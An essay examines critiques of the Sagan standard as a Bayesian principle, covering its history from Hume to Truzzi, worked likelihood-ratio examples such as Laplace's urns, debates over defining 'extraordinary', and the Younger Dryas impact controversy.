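# Critiques of the Sagan standard as a principle of Bayesian reasoning

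## What does the Sagan standard require when it is put in terms of probability?

The Sagan standard is the maxim that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. It is named after the American astronomer Carl Sagan, who popularised it in 1979. Sceptics use it mostly against reports of the paranormal, but scientists also use it in ordinary disputes with each other, such as whether a new species of tapir exists. Many of its defenders read it as a consequence of Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising probabilities in light of evidence. On that reading, an extraordinary claim is an improbable one, and the theorem determines how strong the evidence must be before anyone should believe it. Some critics object that Sagan never defined "extraordinary". The geologist David Deming would reserve the word for claims that a large body of existing observations contradicts. Other critics object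 that scientists use the maxim to dismiss awkward findings, or that it is true but uninformative.

### Where the maxim comes from

The idea is much older than the wording. In "Of Miracles" (1748), the Scottish philosopher David Hume wrote that a wise man "proportions his belief to the evidence", and that testimony loses force as the event it describes becomes more unusual. From this he drew the maxim that no testimony can establish a miracle unless its falsehood would be more miraculous than the event. The pamphleteer Peter Annet had made a similar point before Hume. In *Hume's Abject Failure* (2000), the philosopher of science John Earman quotes Annet as saying that an extraordinary history "should have more than common proof".

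The modern phrase appeared in 1975, when Marcello Truzzi, a sceptic, wrote in *Parapsychology Review* that extraordinary claims require extraordinary proof. Sagan used "evidence" instead of "proof" in *Broca's Brain* (1979). He was describing a quarrel between people who wanted to combat everything that seemed like pseudoscience and people who wanted to judge each issue on its merits, with the burden of proof on the proposer. Sagan sided with the second group, and wrote just before the famous sentence that the extraordinary "should certainly be pursued". He meant a rule for weighing strange claims, which presupposes that somebody investigates them.

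### Bayes' theorem in odds form

Write H for a claim and E for a piece of evidence. Bayes' theorem gives the probability of H in the light of E as P(H) × P(E | H) ÷ P(E), where P(E | H) is the probability of E if H is true. The denial of H has a matching expression, also with P(E) underneath. Dividing one expression by the other removes P(E) and leaves the odds form:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

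The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. Prior odds use the claim's prior probability, which is its probability given background knowledge before considering the evidence, and posterior odds use its posterior probability, which takes the evidence into account. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false.

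A claim with a prior probability of 1 in 10,000 has prior odds of 1 to 9,999, so it becomes more probable than not only if the likelihood ratio exceeds 9,999. A claim with a prior probability of 1 in 2 needs only a ratio above 1. On the Bayesian reading, "extraordinary evidence" just means evidence with a likelihood ratio large enough to outweigh the odds against the claim.

Such a ratio can come from several weaker observations rather than one spectacular one. Four independent items of evidence, each favouring the claim by 10 to 1, multiply to 10,000, which takes the posterior odds to 10,000 to 9,999, just above even. After three items the probability of the claim is only about 9 per cent, and a fifth would raise it to 91 per cent. The items are independent if, whether the claim is true or false, learning one does not change the probability of the next. Four readings from the same faulty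 instrument are not independent, and anyone who multiplies their ratios as if they were will end up far too confident.

A high likelihood ratio requires evidence that would be improbable if the claim were false. The numerator is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, which cannot exceed 1, so a ratio above 9,999 requires evidence that would have less than a 1 in 9,999 chance of occurring if the claim were false. An observation that is certain if the claim is true, but has a 70 per cent chance of occurring if it is false, has a ratio of about 1.4.

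Evidence can also support a claim without making it believable. In the example, one piece of evidence with a likelihood ratio of 10 to 1 raises the claim's probability from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 1,000, which is still far too low to make it believable. In *Tall Tales and Testimony to the Miraculous*, the philosopher Lydia McGrew uses Richard Swinburne's terms for this difference. An argument is C-inductive if it raises the probability of its conclusion at all, and P-inductive if it raises it above one half. The Sagan standard concerns P-inductive arguments, so weak evidence that doesn't meet it is still evidence.

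### The lottery objection

We seem to believe very improbable things on slight evidence every day. Richard Price, who had his friend Thomas Bayes's essay on probability published after Bayes's death, made this point against Hume in the 1760s. In his example, as Earman (1993) retells it in *Bayes, Hume, and Miracles*, a newspaper reports that ticket 11,423 won the lottery. The more tickets there are, the less probable that result was beforehand, yet nobody trusts the newspaper less because the lottery was large. Price concluded that improbability by itself does not weaken testimony. More recently, the Christian apologist William Lane Craig has also used lotteries to argue that sceptics hold miracles to a standard they apply nowhere else.

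Two examples in Pierre-Simon Laplace's *Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (1814) help answer this question. Both involve a witness who is right nine times in ten. In the first, somebody draws a ball from an urn of 1,000 numbered balls, and the witness announces number 79. In the second, the urn holds 999 black balls and one white ball, and the witness announces white. Drawing number 79 and drawing the white ball each had a prior probability of 1 in 1,000.

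In 10,000 draws from the numbered urn, number 79 comes up about 10 times, and the witness reports it correctly 9 times. The witness makes 999 mistakes on the other 9,990 draws, but these are spread over 999 wrong numbers, so only about one is a false report of 79. About nine in ten reports of 79 are therefore true. In 10,000 draws from the other urn, the white ball also comes up about 10 times, and the witness reports it correctly 9 times. But all 999 mistakes about black balls are false reports of white, because white is the only wrong answer the witness can give. Of the 1,008 reports of white, 9 are true.

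| | Number 79 among 1,000 | One white ball among 999 black |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prior odds | 1 to 999 | 1 to 999 |
| Probability of the report if true | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Probability of the report if false | 0.1 ÷ 999, about 0.0001 | 0.1 |
| Likelihood ratio | 8,991 | 9 |
| Posterior probability | 9/10 | 9/1008, under 1 per cent |

The strength of a report as evidence depends on how probable that particular false report is, so it differs from the witness's overall accuracy of nine in ten. To report 79 falsely, Price's newspaper would have to get the number wrong and then print 79 out of 999 possible wrong numbers, which gives the report a likelihood ratio of nearly 9,000. The newspaper therefore supplies extraordinary evidence, even though it doesn't look extraordinary.

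The result depends on an assumption, which Laplace recognized, that the witness is no more likely to report 79 falsely than any other number. If the witness has a side bet on 79, so that every false report is "79", the likelihood ratio drops to 9 and the posterior probability to 9/1008, as with the white ball. Price accepted that the desire to deceive could undermine testimony but, as Earman points out, wrongly supposed that honest error could not. An honest witness who sometimes mistakes black for white is enough to produce the second column of the table.

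Which urn a disputed claim resembles depends on the case. Earman's example is a report that a man walked across a lake. If the alternative is always an empty lake, and the witness has some fixed tendency to see a figure on it, the white ball is the right model. If the alternatives look different from one another (an empty lake, a man hanging from a balloon by invisible wires), the case becomes more like the numbered balls. Earman adds that for any fallible witness in the white-ball case, some event is so improbable that the witness's word should not persuade us of it. It does not follow that some event with a prior probability above zero is so improbable that no possible witness could establish it.

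Extra witnesses help for the same reason as extra items of evidence. One report of the white ball has a likelihood ratio of 9. Three independent reports have a combined ratio of 729, still short of the 999 required, and four have 6,561, which puts the probability of the white ball at about 87 per cent. Charles Babbage, the designer of early computing machines, used this effect to argue against Hume in 1838. Weak witnesses also help, provided that they are more likely to report the event when it happens than when it doesn't and that their errors are independent. In practice, independence is the harder condition to establish.

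### How common is strong evidence?

If a newspaper report can provide a likelihood ratio in the thousands, such ratios should be common, and Mark Xu argues in *Strong Evidence is Common* that they are. He uses his own name as an example. The prior odds that a stranger is called Mark Xu are, generously, 1 to 1,000,000. Once he has introduced himself, most people would accept a bet at 20 to 1 that his driving licence shows that name. Moving from the prior odds to 20 to 1 takes a likelihood ratio of 20,000,000, which comes just from hearing him say his name.

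The arithmetic is sound if the posterior odds are, and the reasoning is the same as for the numbered balls, since a man who was not Mark Xu would hardly ever give that name. Readers of the essay quickly found limits to the argument. One remarked that a stranger who gave his name as Lee Kuan Yew, the name of Singapore's first prime minister, would arouse suspicion, although that name may be no rarer than Mark Xu. The same reader cited the philosopher William MacAskill's distinction between unlikely and "fishy" outcomes. Any order of a shuffled pack of cards has a probability of about 1 in 10<sup>68</sup>, but a pack in perfect order is fishy because a fairly plausible alternative, that nobody shuffled it, would make that order likely.

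Marcello Herreshoff added that huge likelihood ratios tend to make an obscure claim plausible, but seldom make a plausible claim nearly certain. For example, if one person in a thousand carries a perfect forged licence, checking a licence cannot make anyone more than 99.9 per cent sure of the holder's name.

I trust Xu's argument less where he extends it to ability. He suggests that evidence with a likelihood ratio of 200 to 1, enough to make someone think they are among the top 1 per cent of stock traders, might be easy to come by. (Even odds would take only 99 to 1.) Satvik Beri, who works in data science, answered that hedge-fund managers' results over five years hardly predict their later results. Luck often produces a good trading record, so such a record is weaker evidence than a name given by a source who knows it and picks it out from a million others.

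In 2007 the economist Robin Hanson extended this idea to the act of making a claim. People seldom assert very improbable things without some reason, so an extraordinary claim is already strong evidence for itself. Hanson (2007), *A Model of Extraordinary Claims*, concludes that the maxim is apt when people too easily make claims more extreme than their evidence can justify. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality who was arguing with Hanson at the time, thought it apt whenever the prior probability is very low. He granted that an extraordinary claim is always extraordinary evidence, but replied that it is sometimes not extraordinary enough. For example, people probably lie less often about coffee that breaks the law of conservation of energy than about deaths in the family, but the prior probability of such coffee is so much lower that their word is still not enough evidence.

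In the odds formula, Hanson's argument concerned the denominator of the likelihood ratio, and Yudkowsky's concerned the prior odds. Both belong in the formula, and Hanson built a model that includes both. In it, someone receives a noisy signal about the size of the next disaster, where larger disasters are rarer, and then announces an estimate. The announcer gains from being accurate but also from the attention that a bigger disaster brings. A rational listener lowers the estimate once to correct for attention-seeking and again because large disasters are rare and the announcer is imperfectly rational. Neither correction grows in this model as the claim becomes more improbable, though Hanson conceded that other models might behave differently. He also had not shown that attention-seeking is the larger effect, which was his position in the dispute.

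A claim can be evidence both for an event and against the speaker's honesty. McGrew uses an example from the philosopher Robert Fogelin, in which Henry keeps telling stories about chance meetings with celebrities. She gives each meeting a prior probability of 0.01, gives the same prior to Henry's being an extravagant liar, and assumes that he tells a story only if it is true or he is a liar. After one story, the probability that the meeting happened and the probability that Henry is a liar are each about 50 per cent. After a second story about an unrelated meeting, the probability that he is a liar rises to 99 per cent, and the probability of the first meeting falls to about 2 per cent. Each story supports only one meeting, but every story supports the hypothesis that Henry lies. McGrew argues that Henry loses credibility because of this repetition, whereas Fogelin had blamed the low prior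 probability of all the meetings taken together. On her account, the same problem does not arise with a single report of a single improbable event.

### The charge of triviality

A maxim that follows from a theorem may be too trivial to be worth stating, and Earman makes this objection to Hume's maxim about miracles. He argues that once a witness has testified to a miracle, we should compare the probability that it happened, given the testimony, with the probability that it did not. These add up to 1, so the first is greater exactly when it exceeds one half. Hume's maxim then means that testimony makes a miracle credible only if it makes the miracle more probable than not, which Earman calls an "unhelpful tautology". He also criticizes the moral that Hume's defenders draw from it, that extraordinary claims require extraordinary proofs. Everyone in the eighteenth-century debate knew that miracles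 needed very strong evidence, and some believed they had it. Earman had proposed the same reading of the maxim in 1993, but he then counted it as a virtue that this reading made the maxim a platitude, since Hume had advertised a "general maxim".

In *Earman on Hume on Miracles*, Peter Millican replies that Earman has misread the comparison. Hume wrote of testimony "of such a kind", and Millican takes him to mean the general error rate of that kind of testimony, before anyone considers what it reports. If the error rate f is the same whatever the report, and the event has prior probability m, then a true report of the event has probability m(1 − f) and a false one has probability (1 − m)f. The true report is more probable only if f is smaller than m. Both numbers are available before the testimony arrives, and people can get the comparison wrong.

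Millican imagines Fred, who takes a test for a genetic condition that affects one person in a million. The test is right 99.9 per cent of the time, whether or not the person has the condition, and Fred tests positive. In Millican's experience, most people wrongly judge that Fred very probably has the condition. Among a billion people, the test would find 999 of the 1,000 who have it and wrongly flag 999,999 who don't, so the probability that Fred has it is 1 in 1,002. Psychologists, following the work of Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman in the 1970s, call this mistake the base-rate fallacy. Comparing the test's error rate of one in a thousand with the condition's frequency of one in a million would help Fred, but hearing that he probably has the condition if the test makes that probable would not.

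Millican thinks Hume's maxim needs revising. In 1967 the BBC reported that Foinavon, a 100-to-1 outsider, had won the Grand National after a pile-up at the 23rd fence. Even if one in twenty such bulletins contained a mistake, that error rate would far exceed the prior probability of such a specific story. Listeners were still right to believe it because, as in the lottery example, a mistaken bulletin would almost never have contained that particular story. Under Millican's revised maxim, testimony establishes a miracle only if a report of that miracle, supposing it did not happen, would be less probable than the miracle itself.

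The revision gives the right answer for both of Laplace's urns. A false report of "79" has a probability of about 1 in 10,000, well below the 1 in 1,000 probability of drawing that ball, whereas a false report of "white" has a probability of 1 in 10. Babbage had suggested much the same reading in 1838, and Earman rejected it because the condition it sets is neither necessary nor sufficient for belief. Strictly he is right, but for rare events the condition is very nearly necessary, as he comes close to admitting in a later book. Its insufficiency matters only when a witness might well have kept silent about a real miracle.

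The Sagan standard is therefore trivial as a theorem but still useful in practice. It cannot settle a dispute by itself, because it supplies neither the prior probability nor the likelihood ratio. But it is worth repeating because most people violate it when they read a test result. They also make the opposite mistake of demanding too much evidence for ordinary claims. So8res, in a 2016 entry on the forum LessWrong, draws the corollary that ordinary claims require only ordinary evidence. The entry's example is a manager's complaint that a new employee was not getting his work done, which was unwelcome news to a colleague who liked the man and had argued for hiring him. New employees fail often enough that a senior colleague's word should carry considerable weight, even if the listener would prefer more evidence.

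## Can "extraordinary" be defined without arguing in a circle?

People have to decide which claims are extraordinary before they use the odds formula, because the formula does not identify them. Critics of the Sagan standard suspect that people decide by asking whether a claim already has good evidence. If a claim is extraordinary because it lacks good evidence, and extraordinary evidence is whatever would establish such a claim, then the maxim means only that claims without enough evidence need enough evidence. A sceptic can then reject any new evidence as not extraordinary enough. The Christian apologist Greg Koukl complains that sceptics treat the evidence for Christianity this way, which he calls self-serving and circular because the sceptic's starting point has guaranteed the conclusion (*Rapid Fire pt. 5*, 2026).

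A definition is not circular in this way if people can apply it before they look at the disputed evidence. There are at least four definitions, and all of them meet this condition to some degree. They differ more in whether they pick out the right claims.

### Unexpected by whom?

Three years after publishing his phrase, Marcello Truzzi tried to clarify it in *On the Extraordinary* (1978), where he wrote that something is extraordinary when it is unexpected. Deming (2016), in *Do Extraordinary Claims Require Extraordinary Evidence?*, objects that unexpectedness is an observer's psychological reaction, which nobody can measure objectively, so Truzzi only swapped one ambiguous word for another. Deming quotes as a concession Truzzi's remark that how much a strange event surprises us depends on our own experience and background.

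Deming ends his quotation too early, because in the next sentence Truzzi wrote that it is far easier to judge how extraordinary something is in relation to existing scientific theory. He urged scientists to do so before judging whether the thing exists. Truzzi had already distinguished what surprises scientists from what surprises other people. An adult 30 inches tall would amaze most people, but not a scientist who knows that such people are possible. A zoologist might be astonished by an animal that scientists list as extinct, while the local people have seen it for years. For scientific purposes, Truzzi wanted to judge extraordinariness against the general body of scientific knowledge at the time.

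That measure exists before any new report comes in, so the definition is not circular. It can also contradict intuition. Truzzi found that many scientists thought telepathy more believable than Bigfoot, and he argued that Bigfoot should be the more believable of the two. A new ape would add one species to zoology, whereas telepathy would force psychologists to rethink much of their subject, and precognition would challenge physics as well.

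The difficulty is that a claim can be improbable without upsetting much theory. A population of large apes in North America would upset very little, but it is still unlikely, because none of the many hunters and drivers there has produced a carcass. Truzzi also gave no rule for how much more evidence a claim needs as it becomes more surprising, though he did offer a ranking, which is more than Deming credits him with.

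### A million observations against a million and one

Deming's own definition, which he credits to Hume, is much stricter. A claim is extraordinary only if there is overwhelming evidence of its "exact antithesis". Extraordinary evidence is then just a very large number of ordinary observations. In his example, if people have seen a piece of lead fall a million times when they let go of it, it takes a million and one observations of it staying suspended in the air to outweigh them and establish that it will. A claim that is merely novel or unpopular needs no extra evidence, which Deming hopes will stop people from using the maxim to suppress research.

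The definition isn't circular, because anyone could in principle count the contrary observations before the new one arrives. The problem is how Deming uses the count.

If the million and one observations of floating lead came in, the sensible conclusion would be that lead floats about half the time, or that something unknown distinguishes the two sets of trials, not that lead simply floats. Far fewer observations would establish that lead had floated once. Suppose a careful observer would certainly report floating if it happened, and would wrongly report it in one of every thousand ordinary falls. If three such observers, whose errors are independent, all reported floating, the likelihood ratio would be a billion, easily enough to overcome prior odds of a million to one against. Three observations can outweigh a million because the million falls only show how rare floating is, while the three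 reports concern what happened on this occasion.

Richard Price saw part of this in the 1760s. In a passage that Earman quotes, Price imagines a solid of unknown construction that has turned up the same face in a million throws. Price says that we could not be certain of seeing that face on any particular future throw, and would not have "the least probability" that no other face would ever turn up. If we follow Bayes and start by treating every possible frequency of that face as equally likely, then after a million identical throws the probability of a different face on the next throw is 1 in 1,000,002, but the probability of at least one different face in the next million throws is about one half. A long uniform record is strong evidence about the next case but much weaker evidence that there will never be an exception. Earman notes that physicists act accordingly when they spend time and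 money looking for proton decay, which nobody has ever seen.

Subtracting opposing chances gives the wrong probability even for a single die. Vanderburgh (2005), in *Of Miracles and Evidential Probability*, takes the five chances in six that a die will not land on six and subtracts the one chance that it will. That leaves four sixths against, or two sixths in favour, when the right answer is one sixth. Vanderburgh still defends Hume, who recommended subtraction. Following the philosopher Dorothy Coleman, he argues that Hume's degrees of proof were never meant to obey the mathematics of chance. In his view, they belong to an older tradition that uses a scale from unproved to proved, like the medieval legal rule that two witnesses make a full proof and one makes half a proof. This may well answer the objection to Hume, but it doesn't help Deming, whose version sets one number against another.

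Deming also requires that the earlier trials were "identical in all respects" to the new one. If even one parameter has changed, he says, the balance shifts from a thousand to one against the claim to one to nothing in its favour. This rule keeps flying machines and cold fusion out of the extraordinary class, as he wants, but read strictly it keeps out every other claim too, including the floating lead. A new piece of lead in a new room differs from every piece dropped before, so the earlier drops would not count as evidence against a report that it floated.

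Deming would presumably answer that wings and engines make a difference and the room does not. He would be right, but we know this from mechanics and could not have learned it by counting identical trials. Choosing the reference class, the set of past cases from which to take a probability, requires background theory. Deming's definition therefore depends on the same sort of judgement as Truzzi's.

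### Did Hume mean this?

Deming has some support in Hume's text, since Hume wrote that when experiences conflict we should "deduct the smaller number from the greater". But Hume used "extraordinary" for something milder than Deming's definition allows. As Millican explains in *Weighing Up Hume’s ‘Of Miracles’* (2025), Hume first discusses testimony to "extraordinary" or "marvellous" events, then turns to miracles, which violate a law of nature and have uniform experience against them. Deming applies what Hume wrote about miracles to the word Hume used for lesser events.

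Hume's story of an Indian prince shows the difference. The prince refused to believe the first reports he heard of water freezing, and Hume thought that he reasoned "justly". In John Locke's earlier version, a Dutch ambassador tells the King of Siam that water in cold countries gets hard enough to carry an elephant. The king, who had believed the ambassador's other strange stories, is now sure that he is lying. The prince had seen only liquid water, and only in a warm climate. A cold climate changes one parameter, so on Deming's rule the prince's experience would not count against ice at all, and ice would not be an extraordinary claim. Hume explained in a footnote why freezing water was extraordinary to the prince but not miraculous. Deming himself mentions someone from the tropics who would regard solid water as an extraordinary claim, but his later definition excludes it.

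Another of Hume's examples is even harder to reconcile with Deming's arithmetic. Hume imagined learned observers and historians all over the world agreeing that the earth had once been dark for eight days, and he allowed that such testimony could justify belief. By Deming's arithmetic, belief would be justified only if the eight dark days outnumbered all the ordinary mornings on record, which they could not.

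Millican gives a reason to doubt that exactly contrary cases are what matter, even for miracles. Christians agree that the dead normally stay dead but hold that God made an exception for Jesus, so another million people staying dead would be no evidence against the resurrection. In Millican's view, the lack of any good evidence for supernatural intervention in general is what justifies rejecting a report of a miracle. This is broad background knowledge that bears on the resurrection without being exactly contrary to it.

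Bayesians should be careful about claiming Hume, too. *Hume on Proof and Mathematical Probability* (Loftus, 2022) reviews a later book by Vanderburgh, who hopes commentators will give up mathematical readings of Hume altogether. The definitions of "extraordinary" have to be judged on their own merits, whoever is right about Hume.

### Caesar's last breath

The astrobiologist Sean McMahon thinks that "extraordinary" covers several different kinds of claim. He opens *Carl Sagan was wrong* with the murder of Julius Caesar and the popular factoid that each of us inhales a few molecules of Caesar's last breath every minute. That breath, like any ordinary one, contained about 10<sup>22</sup> molecules, and the atmosphere contains about 10<sup>44</sup>. If the air has mixed thoroughly since 44 BC, about one molecule in 10<sup>22</sup> was in Caesar's last breath, so we inhale about one of them per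 breath on average, or a dozen or so a minute. The claim sounds absurd, but nobody needs extraordinary evidence for it because the arithmetic is easy.

McMahon concludes that only some strange claims need special evidence. Highly improbable claims need highly unambiguous evidence. Claims that conflict with a large body of existing evidence need an explanation that reconciles the new findings with the old. Claims that are merely counterintuitive, like the one about Caesar, need no special evidence. The forum thread *What did Carl Sagan get wrong?* reproduces the passage in which McMahon applies this to his own field. If scientists announced a signal of extraterrestrial life, he expects that everyone would demand extraordinary evidence. He thinks this demand might be unreasonable because we don't know whether life is rare or common, so the claim is neither improbable nor contradicted by existing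 evidence. He thinks people should check for technical mistakes and neglected alternatives, as they should with any result, without asking for anything more.

He is right to separate merely counterintuitive claims from the others. A Bayesian would merge the other two kinds, since existing evidence against a claim helps make it improbable. The case of alien life is less clear. *A Complex Systems Approach to Exoplanet Atmospheric Chemistry* (2023) allows the prior probability of life on other worlds to lie anywhere above 0 and up to 1, which supports McMahon's premise. But this uncertainty doesn't rule out that the claim is improbable.

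Two people who have no idea how common life is can also start from different priors. If one treats every possible fraction of inhabited planets as equally likely, they should give any one planet a prior probability of one half of being inhabited. If the other spreads their belief evenly over the powers of ten, from one planet in a trillion up to all of them, they should give the same planet about 4 per cent. *The Catastrophic Consequences of Agnosticism for Life Searches and a Possible Workaround* (2026) calculates that under another diffuse prior, strong evidence for life would take some 44 trillion observations, all of them positive. The paper calls this figure absurd and concludes that nobody could plausibly establish the existence of life with such a prior.

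A contributor to the forum thread replies that McMahon has missed the point, because the extraordinary claim is that somebody has *found* alien life. This reply has some merit, since announcements of alien life might usually be wrong even if life were common. *Deconstructing Alien Hunting* (2023) gives examples going back to 1780, when the astronomer William Herschel wrote that it was almost absolutely certain that the Moon was inhabited, and adds that no such claim has withstood broader scrutiny. This record makes a new announcement weaker evidence, whatever the prior probability of life. In April 2025 a paper reported a possible signature of life in the atmosphere of the planet K2-18 b. In Astronomy's *How much evidence do scientists need to claim they've found alien life?*, an astronomer who invokes Sagan's phrase writes that most astronomers, including those who reported the signature,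 were not ready to say that alien life exists. McMahon could have endorsed their caution without calling the claim extraordinary.

### A low prior probability, but whose?

Under the Bayesian definition, a claim is extraordinary if its prior probability is low given a stated body of background knowledge. Deming's paper does not discuss Bayes' theorem. It comes closest in a few lines on Laplace's urns, where Deming answers that scientists, unlike mathematicians, never know what is in the urn.

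This definition is not circular because the prior probability and the likelihood ratio are separate quantities. Background knowledge determines the prior before anyone considers the new evidence, and people can estimate the likelihood ratio without agreeing on the prior. A sceptic who calls some evidence "not extraordinary enough" is then making a claim about the prior and the likelihood ratio, and that claim can be wrong.

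Secular Frontier's *Extraordinary Claims Require Extraordinary Evidence (ECREE), Part 3* (2012), a post in a blog series on the maxim, discusses an objection from the blogger T. Kurt Jaros. He argues that whether a claim is extraordinary depends entirely on what you know and believe, so if you know nothing, everything is extraordinary. That conclusion cannot be right on the Bayesian definition, because a claim and its denial cannot both be improbable. Jaros is right, though, that whether a claim is extraordinary depends entirely on what you know and believe, and this has awkward consequences.

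Suppose a sympathiser gives some claim a prior probability of 1 in 1,000, and a sceptic gives it 1 in a trillion. Both see the same evidence and agree that its likelihood ratio is a million. The sympathiser ends up 99.9 per cent sure of the claim, while the sceptic now gives it a probability of about one in a million. Both have applied Bayes' theorem correctly, but the evidence was extraordinary enough to convince only the sympathiser.

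| Independent items of evidence, each with a likelihood ratio of 1,000,000 | Sympathiser | Sceptic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a trillion |
| One | 99.9 per cent | About 1 in a million |
| Two | Almost certain | About 50 per cent |
| Three | Almost certain | 99.9999 per cent |

More evidence of the same quality brings them together quite fast. No amount of evidence would do this if the sceptic had started at exactly zero, because no likelihood ratio can raise a probability of zero. Earman also notes that someone who bets by such probabilities can be led into a bet that they might lose but cannot win.

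Often, however, the evidence people share is weak. Life appeared fairly early in the Earth's history, which some take as a sign that it starts easily. *Bayesian analysis of the astrobiological implications of life's early emergence on Earth* (2011) found that this conclusion depends largely on the choice of prior probability, and that the early start is consistent with life being arbitrarily rare. *Beyond Mediocrity* (2023) likewise found that the choice of an optimistic, pessimistic or agnostic prior influenced the result most. Two astrobiologists could therefore know the same facts and still disagree widely about how easily life starts. The 2011 paper adds that a single case of life with a separate origin would be much stronger evidence.

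People can also disagree about the likelihood ratio. Truzzi described a familiar quarrel in which a critic suggests, without direct evidence, that a parapsychologist may have cheated, and the parapsychologist decides that nothing would convince the critic. Both could be reasoning consistently, as some invented numbers show. Suppose that telepathy, if real, would always give a positive result. The parapsychologist thinks that a false positive happens once in a hundred experiments, independently each time, so five positive results have a combined ratio of ten billion. The critic thinks that, if telepathy is not real, there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the laboratory is making up all its results, so for the critic the ratio can never exceed 1,000, however many positive results that laboratory publishes. One success at an unconnected laboratory might move the critic more than a hundred further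 successes at the first.

Earman finds the same problem with religious miracles, where both the prior probability and the likelihoods are in dispute. There are too few undisputed data to settle them using frequencies. One can reason by analogy from similar witnesses in other cases, but there are no accepted rules for choosing the analogies, so those are disputed too. The philosopher Victor Reppert similarly complains that Bayesian theory explains clearly how to revise a probability but much less clearly how to set the initial one.

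Millican doubts that ordinary inductive evidence can settle the dispute between atheists and believers, because they disagree about whether the usual course of nature indicates what happens when God intervenes. But he describes evidence that ought to persuade both. In his example, the stars move to spell out a verse of St John's Gospel in Greek, people in every inhabited land record it, and their reports reach England separately, with no realistic possibility of collusion. Such evidence could overcome very different priors, because neither side could plausibly attribute it to error or fraud.

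Argument can also change a prior probability. *Strategies and Advice for the Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (2021) warns against confusing the claim that people have set their prior for a hypothesis too low with the claim that the hypothesis is now nearly certain. Its author once thought it extremely improbable that an earlier technological species had lived on Earth, presuming that it would have left obvious traces. The author still thinks it improbable, but no longer puts the probability very close to zero, although nobody has found a relic. Someone who argues for such a revision is not claiming that the species existed, and so does not need extraordinary evidence that it did.

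## Does the standard lead scientists to dismiss anomalies unfairly?

Even a sound maxim can do harm if people use it as an excuse, and Deming thinks scientists have used this one to dismiss anomalies, meaning observations that accepted theory does not explain or seems to forbid. He says they quote it as if that were enough to end the argument. He argues that discoveries begin with anomalies, as when the backward motion of Mars helped to turn astronomers against the Earth-centred system, so a rule that discourages people from studying them protects orthodoxy.

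He adds that orthodox views may not deserve this protection. In 2015 the Open Science Collaboration, a large group of psychologists, repeated published experiments and found that only 47 per cent of the original effect sizes fell within the 95 per cent confidence interval of the new result. Psychologists had presumably accepted most of the original findings without asking for extraordinary evidence.

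### The Younger Dryas impact

Deming's main example concerns the Younger Dryas, a return to near-glacial cold that began about 12,900 years ago and lasted over a thousand years. The traditional explanation is that meltwater from the ice sheets weakened the Atlantic currents that carry heat north. In 2007 Richard Firestone and 25 colleagues proposed instead that a comet or asteroid had hit North America or exploded above it. They also blamed this event for the extinction of the mammoths and other large animals. Their evidence was a thin layer of sediment at ten sites, from California to Belgium, that contained most of the 14 markers they attributed to the impact. These included tiny magnetic spheres, soot, nanodiamonds and iridium, a metal that is rare in the Earth's crust and more common in meteorites.

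The geologists Nicholas Pinter and Scott Ishman replied in January 2008 in the magazine of the Geological Society of America. They quoted Sagan in their first paragraph and said that the impact did not meet his standard. Most of their two-page article is about the evidence, though Deming presents it as a dismissal. They proposed instead that the spheres and iridium came from very small meteorites, which fall all the time and leave both in sediment of every age. They also pointed out that nobody had found a crater or shocked quartz. Firestone's group had suggested that the object exploded in the air, which would leave no crater. Pinter and Ishman answered that objects that explode this way are perhaps 160 metres across at most, while the proposed object was 4 to 5 kilometres across.

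The same article criticised reports of several ocean impacts in the past 10,000 years, each with a giant tsunami. Here Pinter and Ishman could appeal to a prior probability, because astronomers had estimated that impacts able to cause a dangerous tsunami happen about once in 100,000 years. If they strike at random at that rate, the chance of at least one in 10,000 years is about 10 per cent, and the chance of three or more is about 1 in 6,500. But they also collected weather records from two places where the tsunamis were said to have left ridges of sand, and found that the ridges lined up with the prevailing wind, as dunes would.

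Deming also misreports Pinter and Ishman's conclusion when he says they thought "serious consideration" of spectacular stories would use up science's credibility. The phrase "serious consideration" is Deming's, and they were complaining about "science by press release" and about spectacular stories told to explain unspectacular evidence. He would have had a better case against their suggestion that competition for attention and funding helps explain why impact stories are popular, which may be true but isn't evidence of where the iridium came from.

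Supporters of the impact had a serious answer to the rival explanation that the material was ordinary meteorite dust. Bunch, Kennett and Kennett (2008), in *Impacts, mega-tsunami, and other extraordinary claims*, a comment on the article of the same title, calculated that the layer held as much extraterrestrial material as normally falls in 56,500 years. They also said that sediment at one site in New Mexico had stopped building up for a decade at most, far too short a time for that much dust to collect. Pinter and Ishman (2008), replying under the same title, said that the highest iridium readings came from magnetic grains that Firestone's group had separated out, and that iridium in the whole sediment was too scarce to detect at six of the ten sites.

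They then predicted that if the markers come from a steady fall of dust that sometimes becomes concentrated, similar peaks should turn up at many levels in the sediment. An impact would produce a peak at one level. In terms of the odds formula, they were proposing a way to measure the probability of the markers if there had been no impact. They said that the hypothesis might yet be confirmed and that they had "no desire to squelch" new ideas.

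Nobody suppressed the Younger Dryas Impact Hypothesis. In a 2023 review, *Comprehensive refutation of the Younger Dryas Impact Hypothesis (YDIH)*, Holliday, Daulton and colleagues objected, among much else, that publications on the hypothesis put forward varied and sometimes conflicting speculations. Sweatman, Powell and colleagues replied in *Rebuttal of Holliday et al.’s comprehensive Gish gallop*. (A Gish gallop is an attempt to overwhelm an opponent with a large number of weak arguments.) By 2024 they could cite scores of articles in dozens of journals, and some combination of markers at more than 50 sites on five continents. They argued that refuting such a well-established hypothesis takes decisive contrary evidence, in effect demanding extraordinary evidence from the critics.

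The 2008 prediction came up again in February 2026, when PLOS One retracted a paper that had reported shocked quartz from the start of the Younger Dryas at three American sites. According to the journal's *Retraction* (2026), the researchers had not sampled all of the sediment, so nobody could rule out similar peaks at other depths. Pinter and Ishman had asked for that comparison 18 years earlier. On the same day, the journal retracted a paper by the same group on cores from Baffin Bay, in which some of the supposed comet dust was plankton. The corresponding author of both papers told Retraction Watch, for *Controversial comet theory struck by two new retractions*, that the group remained confident in its data and that the core issue was "procedural". The retractions remove some of the evidence for an impact but don't show that none occurred.

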